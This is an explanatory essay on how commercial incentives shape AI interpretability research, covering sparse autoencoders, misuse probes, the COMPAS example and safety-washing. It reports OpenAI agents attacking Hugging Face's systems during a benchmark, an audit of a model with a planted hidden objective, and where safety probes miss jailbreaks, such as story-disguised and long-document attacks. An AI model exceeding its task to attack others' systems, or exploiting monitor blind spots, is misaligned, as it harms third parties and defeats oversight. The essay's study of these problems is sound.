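# How profit motives shape AI interpretability research at large technology firms

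## What interpretability research is and who pays for it

Interpretability research explains how an AI model produces its outputs, in terms people can check. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the companies that sell those products employ many of the field's best-known researchers. Critics and defenders of this arrangement disagree about whether the profit motive decides which problems the researchers study. It is hard to assess a complaint that a company neglects a problem without knowing how researchers would work on it and what they would need.

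### Why a trained network is hard to read

A neural network is essentially a long chain of arithmetic. A sentence enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of stored numbers, called weights, applies a simple rule to the results, often setting negative values to zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. The units that produce these numbers are called neurons. Training sets the weights automatically. It starts from random values and adjusts them slightly, over an enormous number of rounds, to make the outputs score better. An engineer can print every weight of the finished model and still not know why it produced one word rather than another.

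In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts AI models with ordinary software, where a video-game character speaks a line because a programmer wrote it. He writes that training a model is more like growing a plant, because people supply the water and the trellis but the exact shape is hard to predict or explain.

Neural networks are hard to interpret partly because of their size, but also because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Studying neurons one at a time worked for a while in the image models of the 2010s. Researchers found a neuron that detects cars, and showed that it does so partly by combining signals from wheel detectors lower in the picture. But another neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and in language models, Amodei recalls, the vast majority of neurons looked like a jumble of unrelated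 words and concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish that explanation, disputed it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that he and the rest of the field misread the early evidence. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI put the interpretable share at about 1.7% on its most generous measure. In November 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues) added technical results in the same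 direction, reporting that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

Other researchers were less enthusiastic. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood. Hilton and Cammarata are probably measuring different things. A short, true description of what makes one neuron fire doesn't explain what thousands of neurons compute together, and Cammarata concedes that the role of combinations is unsettled. He also works for Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability and benefits if the field looks tractable.

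### Three ways to explain a model

A post-hoc explanation is produced after a decision, for a model that was not built to be understood. For example, if a bank's model rejects a mortgage application, a separate program might rerun the application with small changes, find that another $10,000 of income would have reversed the decision, and report low income as the reason. This tells the applicant something useful about how the model behaves, but the model's internal computation may be quite different from what the explanation suggests.

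The bank could instead use an inherently interpretable model, one whose reasoning people can follow directly. The simplest example is a scorecard, which adds points for income and years in a job and subtracts points for missed payments. The bank lends to anyone whose total is above a set threshold, and applicants can check the sum themselves. Amodei points out that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, which keeps opaque models from being used to make them.

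Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal parts of an existing opaque network and how they compute. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic's researchers found an internal representation of Dallas that triggers one for Texas, which then combines with "capital" to trigger Austin. They call such a chain of parts a circuit. The finding rules out the possibility that the model had simply memorized an answer to that sentence. A researcher can test the finding by suppressing "Texas" and observing what happens to "Austin."

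These types of research overlap. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes training networks in which each neuron has a few dozen connections instead of the usual thousands, in the hope that readable circuits will form from the start. They did for simple behaviors. But nobody has built a model as easy to interpret as a scorecard that can write an essay, so a firm that sells large language models has to choose mostly between post-hoc explanation and mechanistic work.

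### The tools

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with every input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Nearly everything else in the field depends on activations, and researchers can read them only by running the model on a machine they control.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that splits a model's activations into separate features. It takes a list of activations *x*, computes a much longer list *f*, and uses *f* to rebuild *x* as closely as it can. Training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of *f*, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|, where *x̂* is the rebuilt list and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty forces most entries of *f* to zero, so each input activates only a few features, and ideally each feature stands for something a person can name. Anthropic's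 team found one that stood for "genres of music that express discontent." The team extracted over 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

A probe is a far cheaper tool, a small classifier that reads a model's activations to detect one property, such as harmful intent. A researcher collects activations from, say, a thousand harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones, and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. Running the probe afterward costs almost nothing, so it is practical to check every conversation a product handles. A probe alone cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds.

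Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a vector α*v* to its activations *x*, where *v* is a direction that represents a concept and α sets the strength. Anthropic's best-known demonstration was "Golden Gate Claude," a version of its model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations because Anthropic had strongly amplified the feature for the bridge.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, an Anthropic technique for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The technique does not require a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

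### The teams

*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported in September that every frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable models, now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. Three of these companies matter most to the argument about profit.

Anthropic made interpretability central from its founding. Chris Olah, one of the first to attempt a systematic program of mechanistic work, had pursued it at Google and then at OpenAI before helping to start the company. Anthropic's *Research* page lists seven research groups, including interpretability, alignment and economics. For most of its existence, the interpretability team sought a full account of how networks work. Jack Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this aim has given way over the past year to nearer-term safety uses.

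Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had made a similar turn a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, announced the change in December 2025. The same month, the company released what VandeHei and Allen describe as the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. OpenAI's interpretability researchers produced the sparse-circuit work, and some of the field's early research was also done at the company. Olah and Cammarata found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition there in 2019, and both have since left.

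Goodfire is in a different position because it sells interpretability. Its customers include other AI developers, and Anthropic is an investor. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire in 2026.

### What a company controls

A company can shape its interpretability research without forbidding any topic, most plainly by choosing which work to pay salaries for. Managers decide how many researchers to hire and for what, so moving ten of them from mapping features to building probes means more work on probes and less on mapping features.

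Computing power is a more gradual constraint. Fitting an SAE to a large model requires running the model over a lot of text, then training a second network with millions of features on the results. A university group can do this for a small model but will struggle with a large one. Amodei, who wants more academics in the field, says that many parts of it don't need huge computing resources, so the cost probably limits the scale of outside work more than it prevents it.

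Access to the models is harder to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of their main products, and customers who can only send and receive text can't study the models' activations. Outsiders can study good open models, however. Cammarata's team worked on Qwen3-32B and the far larger Kimi K3. Outsiders can do more when a developer also publishes its training data and methods, as the nonprofit institute Ai2 does. In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire used its materials to trace unwanted behavior to individual training examples and test fixes. Open models don't help with questions about a particular closed model. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and studying another developer's model could not have shown why.

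An employer can ordinarily decide whether internal research is published, and the reasons for holding a paper back rarely become public. The terms for outside researchers are easier to see. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine the company's models and safeguards from the inside. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests.

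*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Apollo's conditions, which show how finely a company can control what an outside evaluator publishes. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm. These terms prevent OpenAI from dictating a finding but allow it to leave readers with no means of checking one.

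Goodfire's arrangement is less strict about publication. The company will publish as the work goes on, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz remarks that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

### Why a company would pay for safety research

Reputation is one commercial reason to fund interpretability research. A company that publishes careful research on how its models work internally may look more trustworthy to customers, recruits and officials than one that publishes none. To make use of this motive, Amodei proposes that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that everyone can see which companies behave more responsibly. But a company seeking a better reputation has more reason to fund work that outsiders notice, such as a chatbot that claims to be the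 Golden Gate Bridge, than less visible work, such as a reliable probe.

Regulation gives companies two reasons to spend on interpretability research. Where a rule already requires explanations, as in mortgage lending, a firm that can supply them gains a market its rivals cannot enter. Where no rule exists yet, a firm may fund research to prepare for one, or to persuade lawmakers that none is needed. Amodei opposes, at least for now, requiring companies to examine their models' internals, because he thinks the practice is too new for a law to specify. His point about the science is fair, but it also suits his company, which would have to comply with such a requirement.

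The remaining reason is that interpretability can improve products. A tool that locates the source of a fault helps engineers fix it, and customers pay more for models that fail less. In one Anthropic experiment, a "red team" planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several "blue teams" tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively, though this is weak evidence of how well the tools would work on a flaw that nobody planted. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into "a unique advantage" in industries that value explanations, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more themselves. OpenAI also had a practical reason for its interest in Goodfire. The Information reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with the startup several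 times in the summer of 2026, while staff were scrambling to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches.

A single project can serve all of these reasons at once, so it is difficult for outsiders to tell which one led a company to fund it. A 2024 study of companies' safety research used the same three incentives, which are consistent with very different conclusions about interpretability. Critics hold that profit steers companies toward work that helps them sell or defend their products, and away from the problems the public most needs solved. Defenders answer that commercial demand for reliable models pays for research that nobody else would fund on this scale, and that much of the benefit reaches the public anyway. Others think profit explains little of what the teams study, and that experimental results, the researchers' own convictions and worry about dangerous models explain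 more.

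## The case that profit steers interpretability away from public needs

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the clearest version of the critics' argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which concerns models much simpler than ChatGPT. She holds that courts, hospitals and lenders should use inherently interpretable models for serious decisions, and that post-hoc explanations mostly make it easier to keep using opaque ones. Opaque models remain in use partly because a company can charge for every prediction a secret model makes, but would struggle to charge for a rule that fits on an index card.

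### How secrecy makes money

A model may be a black box because it is too complex for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks secrecy encourages complexity. A competitor could reconstruct a very short formula from its outputs, so an owner who wants to keep selling the formula has a reason to make it longer than the task requires.

Post-hoc explanation suits a company that wants to keep its model secret, because the company can tell a customer why it turned him down without revealing the model. But the explanation may be false. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and even close agreement doesn't show that it uses the same factors as the model. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she has studied, so a second program could imitate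 the model fairly well with a rule about race. The resulting explanation would wrongly attribute a defendant's score to race, which the model never used. In Rudin's reading, European data-protection law doesn't clearly require an explanation to be faithful to the model, so a company might comply with a poor one.

Her most serious point is that a company can sell a model without bearing the consequences of mistakes in its use. A prisoner may serve extra years because a clerk mistyped an answer on his risk questionnaire, while the company that sold the questionnaire loses nothing. She sees the same problem in the credit-rating agencies that assessed mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. Even if no one wants a bad model, the seller has little to gain from making the model easy to check.

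### COMPAS and the three-rule list

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It predicts whether police will arrest a person again after release, and it draws on more than 130 factors. The formula is a trade secret, but it may not be complicated. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand it if the owner published it.

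To find out whether a readable model could do as well, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules and proves that no better list exists by its own measure. Rudin is one of the five authors. The program minimizes

(1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*f* misclassifies person *i*] + λ × (number of rules in *f*),

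where *f* is a rule list and *n* is the number of past cases. The first term is the share of people the list gets wrong, and λ is the price of each extra rule. For the comparison with COMPAS the researchers set λ to 0.005, so the program kept a rule only if it removed at least half a percentage point of error. One of the lists it found is short enough to give in full:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
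- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The test used records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organization ProPublica had collected for its investigation of COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts, built a list from nine, and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been the test. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time on the same people, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of arrest. Accuracy varied by nearly two points from one part to the next, so the methods were about equally accurate despite the half-point gap. The 66.5% is an average across ten slightly different lists with shifting age bands, not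 a score for the exact list above. Random forests and other more complex methods did no better.

COMPAS and the rule list are both wrong about one person in three, and both produce false alarms more often for Black defendants than for white ones. But with the rule list, anyone can see how the racial gap could arise, because the list uses only age, sex and prior offenses, and Black defendants in these records tended to be younger with longer histories. People can then argue about whether a court should use those factors. COMPAS also gives clerks many more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of answers, and the errors are independent, about 73% of 130-item questionnaires will contain at least one error.

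A buyer in this market therefore loses no measurable accuracy by switching to the free list. Profit is a good explanation of why the seller doesn't offer one, but a worse explanation of why courts keep paying. Rudin puts much of the blame on a mistaken belief, not confined to companies, that accurate models have to be complicated. She reproduces a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises, and points out that the chart isn't based on data.

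Rudin comes closest to showing a company steering research in her account of a 2018 contest run by FICO, the credit-scoring firm. FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it, which left no room for a model that needed no explanation. Rudin and her colleagues submitted one anyway and won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the two approaches on FICO's data. The contest did point researchers at the wrong problem, but Rudin's explanation is that the organizers didn't expect a readable model to be possible. A firm that profits from secret scores would have written the same rules, so it is hard to tell whether belief or profit shaped them.

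She thinks only policy can overcome the commercial obstacle. Her stronger proposal would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker one would make sellers report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. A lump-sum payment for a public model could replace license fees. She concedes that too broad a ban might drive companies away from useful work.

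### Whether the argument reaches language models

One objection to Rudin's argument is that nothing like the three-rule list can do what a large language model does. Her claim about accuracy is strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition. For that task, her group built a neural network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples. She doesn't discuss systems that write essays or software. Her proposed ban would not apply to ChatGPT, since no equally capable interpretable model exists.

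OpenAI's sparse-circuit project is the most direct attempt so far to build an interpretable model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest part of each model that could still do the task. These parts were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

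One task was to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it. The researchers could draw the entire mechanism using 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later component uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The models still did the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside such circuits at average values, but performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuits.

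Understanding a second circuit in this much detail let researchers predict a fault. The model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long enough list would dilute the average and make the model close the wrong number of brackets. It did, and long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability. The critics want interpretability to let researchers predict faults like this from the mechanism, before anyone has run into them.

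However, the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

All six researchers worked at OpenAI, which would not welcome the conclusion that it should sell a different kind of model. But they released the weights and code, and later work has used them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested OpenAI's sparse coding model alongside other small models and found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. The approach therefore holds up under further study, at small scale. None of this work suggests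 that OpenAI is withholding an interpretable rival to ChatGPT to protect sales, and a public laboratory would face the same costs in building one.

That leaves critics with a narrower but, I think, better complaint. Gao and colleagues propose two affordable next steps. One is a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. The other is sparse models that imitate a large model only on an important narrow matter such as deception. Neither would be a product, so whether a company pays for them is a fairer test of the profit motive than whether it rebuilds its flagship. Rudin's original argument still applies wherever a firm sells a language model for a job that a scorecard could do, such as ranking loan applicants from the numbers on a form.

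### The safety-washing charge

Another accusation is that companies fund and publish research that improves their reputation for safety more than it improves safety. This is called safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, accused Anthropic of it in May 2024, after the company published its work on extracting features from Claude 3 Sonnet with sparse autoencoders.

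Casper had made ten predictions about that paper in advance. In *EIS XIII* (2024) he judged that it had achieved three of them, including a proof of concept for a useful kind of task. It hadn't shown that the method could find and remove a harmful behavior as well as competing methods could. He also scored the paper, adding 1 − *p* for each thing it did and subtracting *p* for each thing it didn't do, where *p* was the probability he had given. The total was −0.74, which means the paper achieved three items when his probabilities implied 3.74. This small shortfall is, on its own, weak evidence for doubting anyone's motives.

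His better evidence is the pattern of the work and how Anthropic presented it. He called the experiments brilliant, but thought they relied on hand-picked examples and should have compared the method with less resource-intensive ways of changing a model's behavior. The paper made sweeping statements about how interpretable the features were. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't put such papers through peer review and that its staff promoted each one heavily. He began to wonder whether the agenda was partly "safety washing to score points in social media, news, and government."

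The charge matters most in government. Casper pointed to a policy memo in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz falsely told officials that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and used the claim to argue against safety rules. Readers of *EIS XIII* objected that the investors were responsible for the false claim, since Anthropic had stated plainly in its paper how much remained unsolved. Casper called the objection basically fair, though he still thought confident headline claims had contributed to the misunderstanding. Another reader defended the research itself, arguing that outsiders can run many of the comparisons Casper wanted but can't test whether a method works on a large commercial model, so a company does something useful by running that experiment first.

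Anthropic's strongest answer, a practical test, came ten months later. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which teams looked for a concealed goal planted in a model, evidently the same red-team exercise that Amodei recounts. According to the researchers' own summary, which has the same title, three of the four teams found the goal. They used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and probed the model's behavior from outside, so the result doesn't establish how much the autoencoders added. A follow-up compared eight auditing techniques, which is much closer to what Casper had asked for than another collection of example features.

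Amodei also gives reasons for the research that are unlikely to attract paying customers. One is that opacity makes it harder to judge whether AI systems are, or might become, sentient and deserving of rights. Critics can reply that raising such questions is also good publicity. But almost any interesting paper helps a company's image, so the safety-washing charge can't establish why a company did the work by showing that its image benefited.

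The value of this image is uncertain. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), mechanistic interpretability probably does little for a company's reputation with most customers, because they won't notice it, but helps the company recruit technical staff, who will. Recruits and officials are a smaller audience than the public, but they may matter more to a company that needs scarce researchers and light regulation.

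Some critics also dispute which dangers AI companies focus on. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, accuses Anthropic of having marketed itself with a "veneer of safety." She is criticizing its safety policies in general, which in her view emphasize future catastrophes and neglect ordinary harms such as chatbot errors. Her objection would apply even if interpretability tools beat the alternatives, as Casper wanted, because a tool that detects scheming does little for someone whom a chatbot has misinformed.

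### What company researchers concede

Company researchers have acknowledged the problem in general terms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey with more than two dozen authors, ends section 4.2 with a paragraph on corporate interests. Its authors include Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, and Casper. A disclaimer states that the paper's views are not necessarily those of any one author, so the paragraph may not reflect what Lindsey or Nanda thinks. Still, people who work for the companies put their names to a survey that treats corporate interests as a subject for the field.

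Olah went further in May 2026, in a speech at the Vatican's presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, a formal letter of church teaching. Anthropic published the speech as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026). He said that every frontier lab, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing." He listed the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, along with geopolitics, pride and ambition. He argued that good intentions don't remove these influences, so AI needs outside critics, "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend."

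Olah leads Anthropic's interpretability research, and Fortune (2026) described him as a billionaire, so he has more reason than most to play down the pressure. But he risked little by admitting it. He named no project that Anthropic had dropped or distorted for money, and he was speaking as part of a company initiative to broaden discussion of AI. He also listed pressures other than profit. A researcher who wants to be first with a striking result may neglect dull but useful work out of pride, and would do the same at a university.

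### Research whose benefits go to other people

According to the economic argument, a firm can neglect public needs without acting in bad faith or keeping secrets. Research can produce external benefits, which are gains that go to people other than the firm that paid for it. A profit-seeking firm compares a project's cost with the part of the gain it can keep, so it will turn down some projects that would be well worth funding for society as a whole.

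Suppose researchers at OpenAI could develop a reliable way to tell when a model is concealing its aims. If they published it, Google and Anthropic could use it for free, and the public would be safer around all three companies' models. OpenAI would benefit only through its own products and perhaps some goodwill. It could keep the method secret to preserve an advantage, but most of the public benefit would be lost. It could also sell the method, as Goodfire sells its tools, and recover part of the value from other developers, but it couldn't charge the public for the accidents the method prevented.

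The profit motive affects which topics firms study as well as how much they spend, because firms can keep more of the gain from some projects than from others. A company gets most of the benefit from a probe that catches harmful requests in its own chatbot, while a method that lets outsiders inspect any developer's model benefits everyone else and may leave the developer worse off. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* raises the possibility that companies worry progress in interpretability would hasten burdensome regulation that depends on it. A profit-seeking firm with that worry would have a reason to avoid the research even if it cost nothing.

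However, Anthropic had produced 12 of the 17 mechanistic interpretability papers counted in the same study, and the study suggests that the company's particular values and history may explain this better than incentives that all AI companies share. The economic argument also doesn't show how large the shortfall is. A firm can spend far less on interpretability than the public would want and still spend more than anyone else.

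## The case that commercial demand pays for interpretability

Defenders of company research argue that AI companies fund interpretability because they lose sales when nobody can explain their models. Amodei made this argument in 2025 about several markets, including mortgage lending. Firms avoid language models in other high-stakes financial work and in safety-critical jobs because developers can't set firm limits on what the models will do, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. A developer that could show how serious its model's errors might be would have something new to sell these firms. Scientists are another possible market. Their models predict DNA and protein data well, but scientists learn little biology from them because the patterns the models have found are hard for people to understand.

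Self-interest is enough to motivate this research. The first developer to offer good explanations wins the customers, its rivals respond with their own research, and the field grows. Amodei's advice to competitors followed this logic. He added that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups and wanted its tools to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

One difficulty is that an advantage over rivals lasts only while the rivals lack it, so a company that finds a method customers will pay for has a reason to keep it secret. Another is that Amodei was making a forecast, and he named no customer who had chosen a model because its developer could explain it. Since then, the clearest commercial use has been probes that monitor for misuse with little computation, which is a more modest use than explaining a model.

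### Why a probe is a cheap monitor

Companies that sell language models try to stop people from using them to plan cyberattacks or make weapons. They train the models to refuse, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the training. One remedy is to have a second language model read every conversation and flag misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that this could double the cost of running the product if the second model is as capable as the first.

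A probe avoids most of that cost because it reuses work the first model has already done. To answer a user, the model has to turn each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of activations at every layer. A second model would start again from the text and pass every token through all its own layers. The simplest probe just takes the existing activations *x* for a token, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

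*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the estimated probability that the conversation is harmful. If *p* is above a set threshold, the company can block the reply or send the conversation for a closer check.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much computation a probe saves on Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google has published. A probe attached to every layer of the 27-billion-weight version reads 46 lists of 4,096 numbers per token. It does one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate monitor built on the small 4-billion-weight version needs about two operations per weight, or 8 billion per token. The monitor therefore needs about 21,000 times as much computation as the probe, even though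 it is a fairly weak model.

Only the developer of a closed model can attach a probe to it, because outsiders can't read the model's activations. The developer therefore keeps most of the gain from the probe, which makes the investment easy to justify.

### What the probes cost and catch

Anthropic's first published system of this kind used separate language models as monitors. It added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its use. In the newest version, a probe watches every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a specially trained copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A weighted average of the two scores then decides. The researchers compared four designs:

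| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on input and output | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One model that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two models in sequence, no probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe cut costs by a factor of eight compared with the best design without one. It didn't reduce refusals, since both of the middle designs refused slightly less traffic. It may not have improved security either, because the jailbreak rates are based on very few cases. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts against the final design and five in 569,000 against the version without a probe. But cost was the main obstacle, and the new design would add less than 1% to the cost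 of running a model if the older one still added 23%.

Google DeepMind's results are similar. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini. Their chosen probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as monitoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, and had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash. However, the error measure counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a low error does not mean that few attacks were missed. The probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several messages, compared with 14% for Flash, and 42% of attacks disguised as stories, compared with 21% for Flash.

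Long documents were the hardest case. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole text missed 99% of attacks in prompts of several hundred thousand tokens, because the harmless material diluted the signal. Averaging over ten-token windows and keeping the highest result cut the miss rate to 3%. The best overall accuracy came from using Flash only when the probe's result was inconclusive. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

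A more recent paper, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), compares Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, with a probe attached to Beam, a large model made by the researchers' employer, Reflection AI. It divides long working sessions into chunks, each covering one request or action. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks and Kimi caught 72.7%, but the probe also raised false alarms on 10.8% of harmless chunks, against 7.2% for Kimi. The two were almost equal at detecting whether a session contained any harm, at 94.1% and 92.6%, with similar rates of false alarms. The probe was mostly better at locating the harm, which helps a company interrupt an attack without ending the whole session.

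The language models were also better at judging single requests at low false-alarm rates, and they rarely interrupted honest programmers. At the same settings, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and Kimi flagged 0.03%, although the probe monitored each session continuously while Kimi judged it as a whole.

Running a probe also takes some computing power. When the probe shared the four processors that ran Beam, it cut output by 4.8% with 64 people using the model at once, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but the company has to pay for that processor.

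Companies are clearly willing to pay for interpretability work such as misuse probes. Alfano and colleagues list earlier ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Goodfire, all published in 2026. The public benefit of such probes can be uneven, however. Goodfire described how it built probes into the software that runs Kimi K3 but didn't release the code, whereas Reflection AI published instructions for adding its probe to two widely used open-source programs.

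### Goodfire as a test of the market

In a large AI company, it is hard to separate the value of interpretability from the value of everything else the company sells. Goodfire is a better test because interpretability is its whole business. In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire had guessed in its 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability* that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, so the amount it raised came to about $1 million for each of them.

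Goodfire mainly sells the ability to find out why a model has gone wrong. Its essay gives the example of an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model felt "off," but they could not trace that impression to a specific change. OpenAI released the update, and the problem became clear only when users complained. Goodfire argues that good debugging tools might have given the testers evidence for their concerns. That is plausible but untested, and OpenAI could also have delayed the release based on those concerns alone.

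It has also studied Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, and found that a species' place on the tree of life can be recovered from the model's activations. This work fits the scientific market in Amodei's forecast, where buyers want to understand what a model has learned. For Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, it has built probes that find personal data in messages to AI agents. This fits the monitoring part of the forecast, since Rakuten needs only correct answers from the probes.

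The most striking sign of demand is OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire. In November 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had considered paying more than $5 billion, at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Security breaches prompted that interest, probably including the attack on Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, says the agents involved in that attack carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. A company in that position would pay a lot to learn what had gone wrong inside its models.

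OpenAI did not buy Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. OpenAI instead took it on as one of its four embedded assessors. The $5 billion is therefore what one worried buyer was prepared to consider paying, not steady income. The February valuation isn't steady income either, since investors pay for what they expect a company to earn. Both prices support the view that profit can bring money into interpretability, but they are weak evidence that customers already spend much on it.

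### The dispute over training

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to shape models during training as well as to inspect them afterward, an approach it calls intentional design. OpenAI wants something close to this from Goodfire. The main aim of Goodfire's work there, in a description Mowshowitz quotes, is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment." Some safety researchers think one version of intentional design is dangerous.

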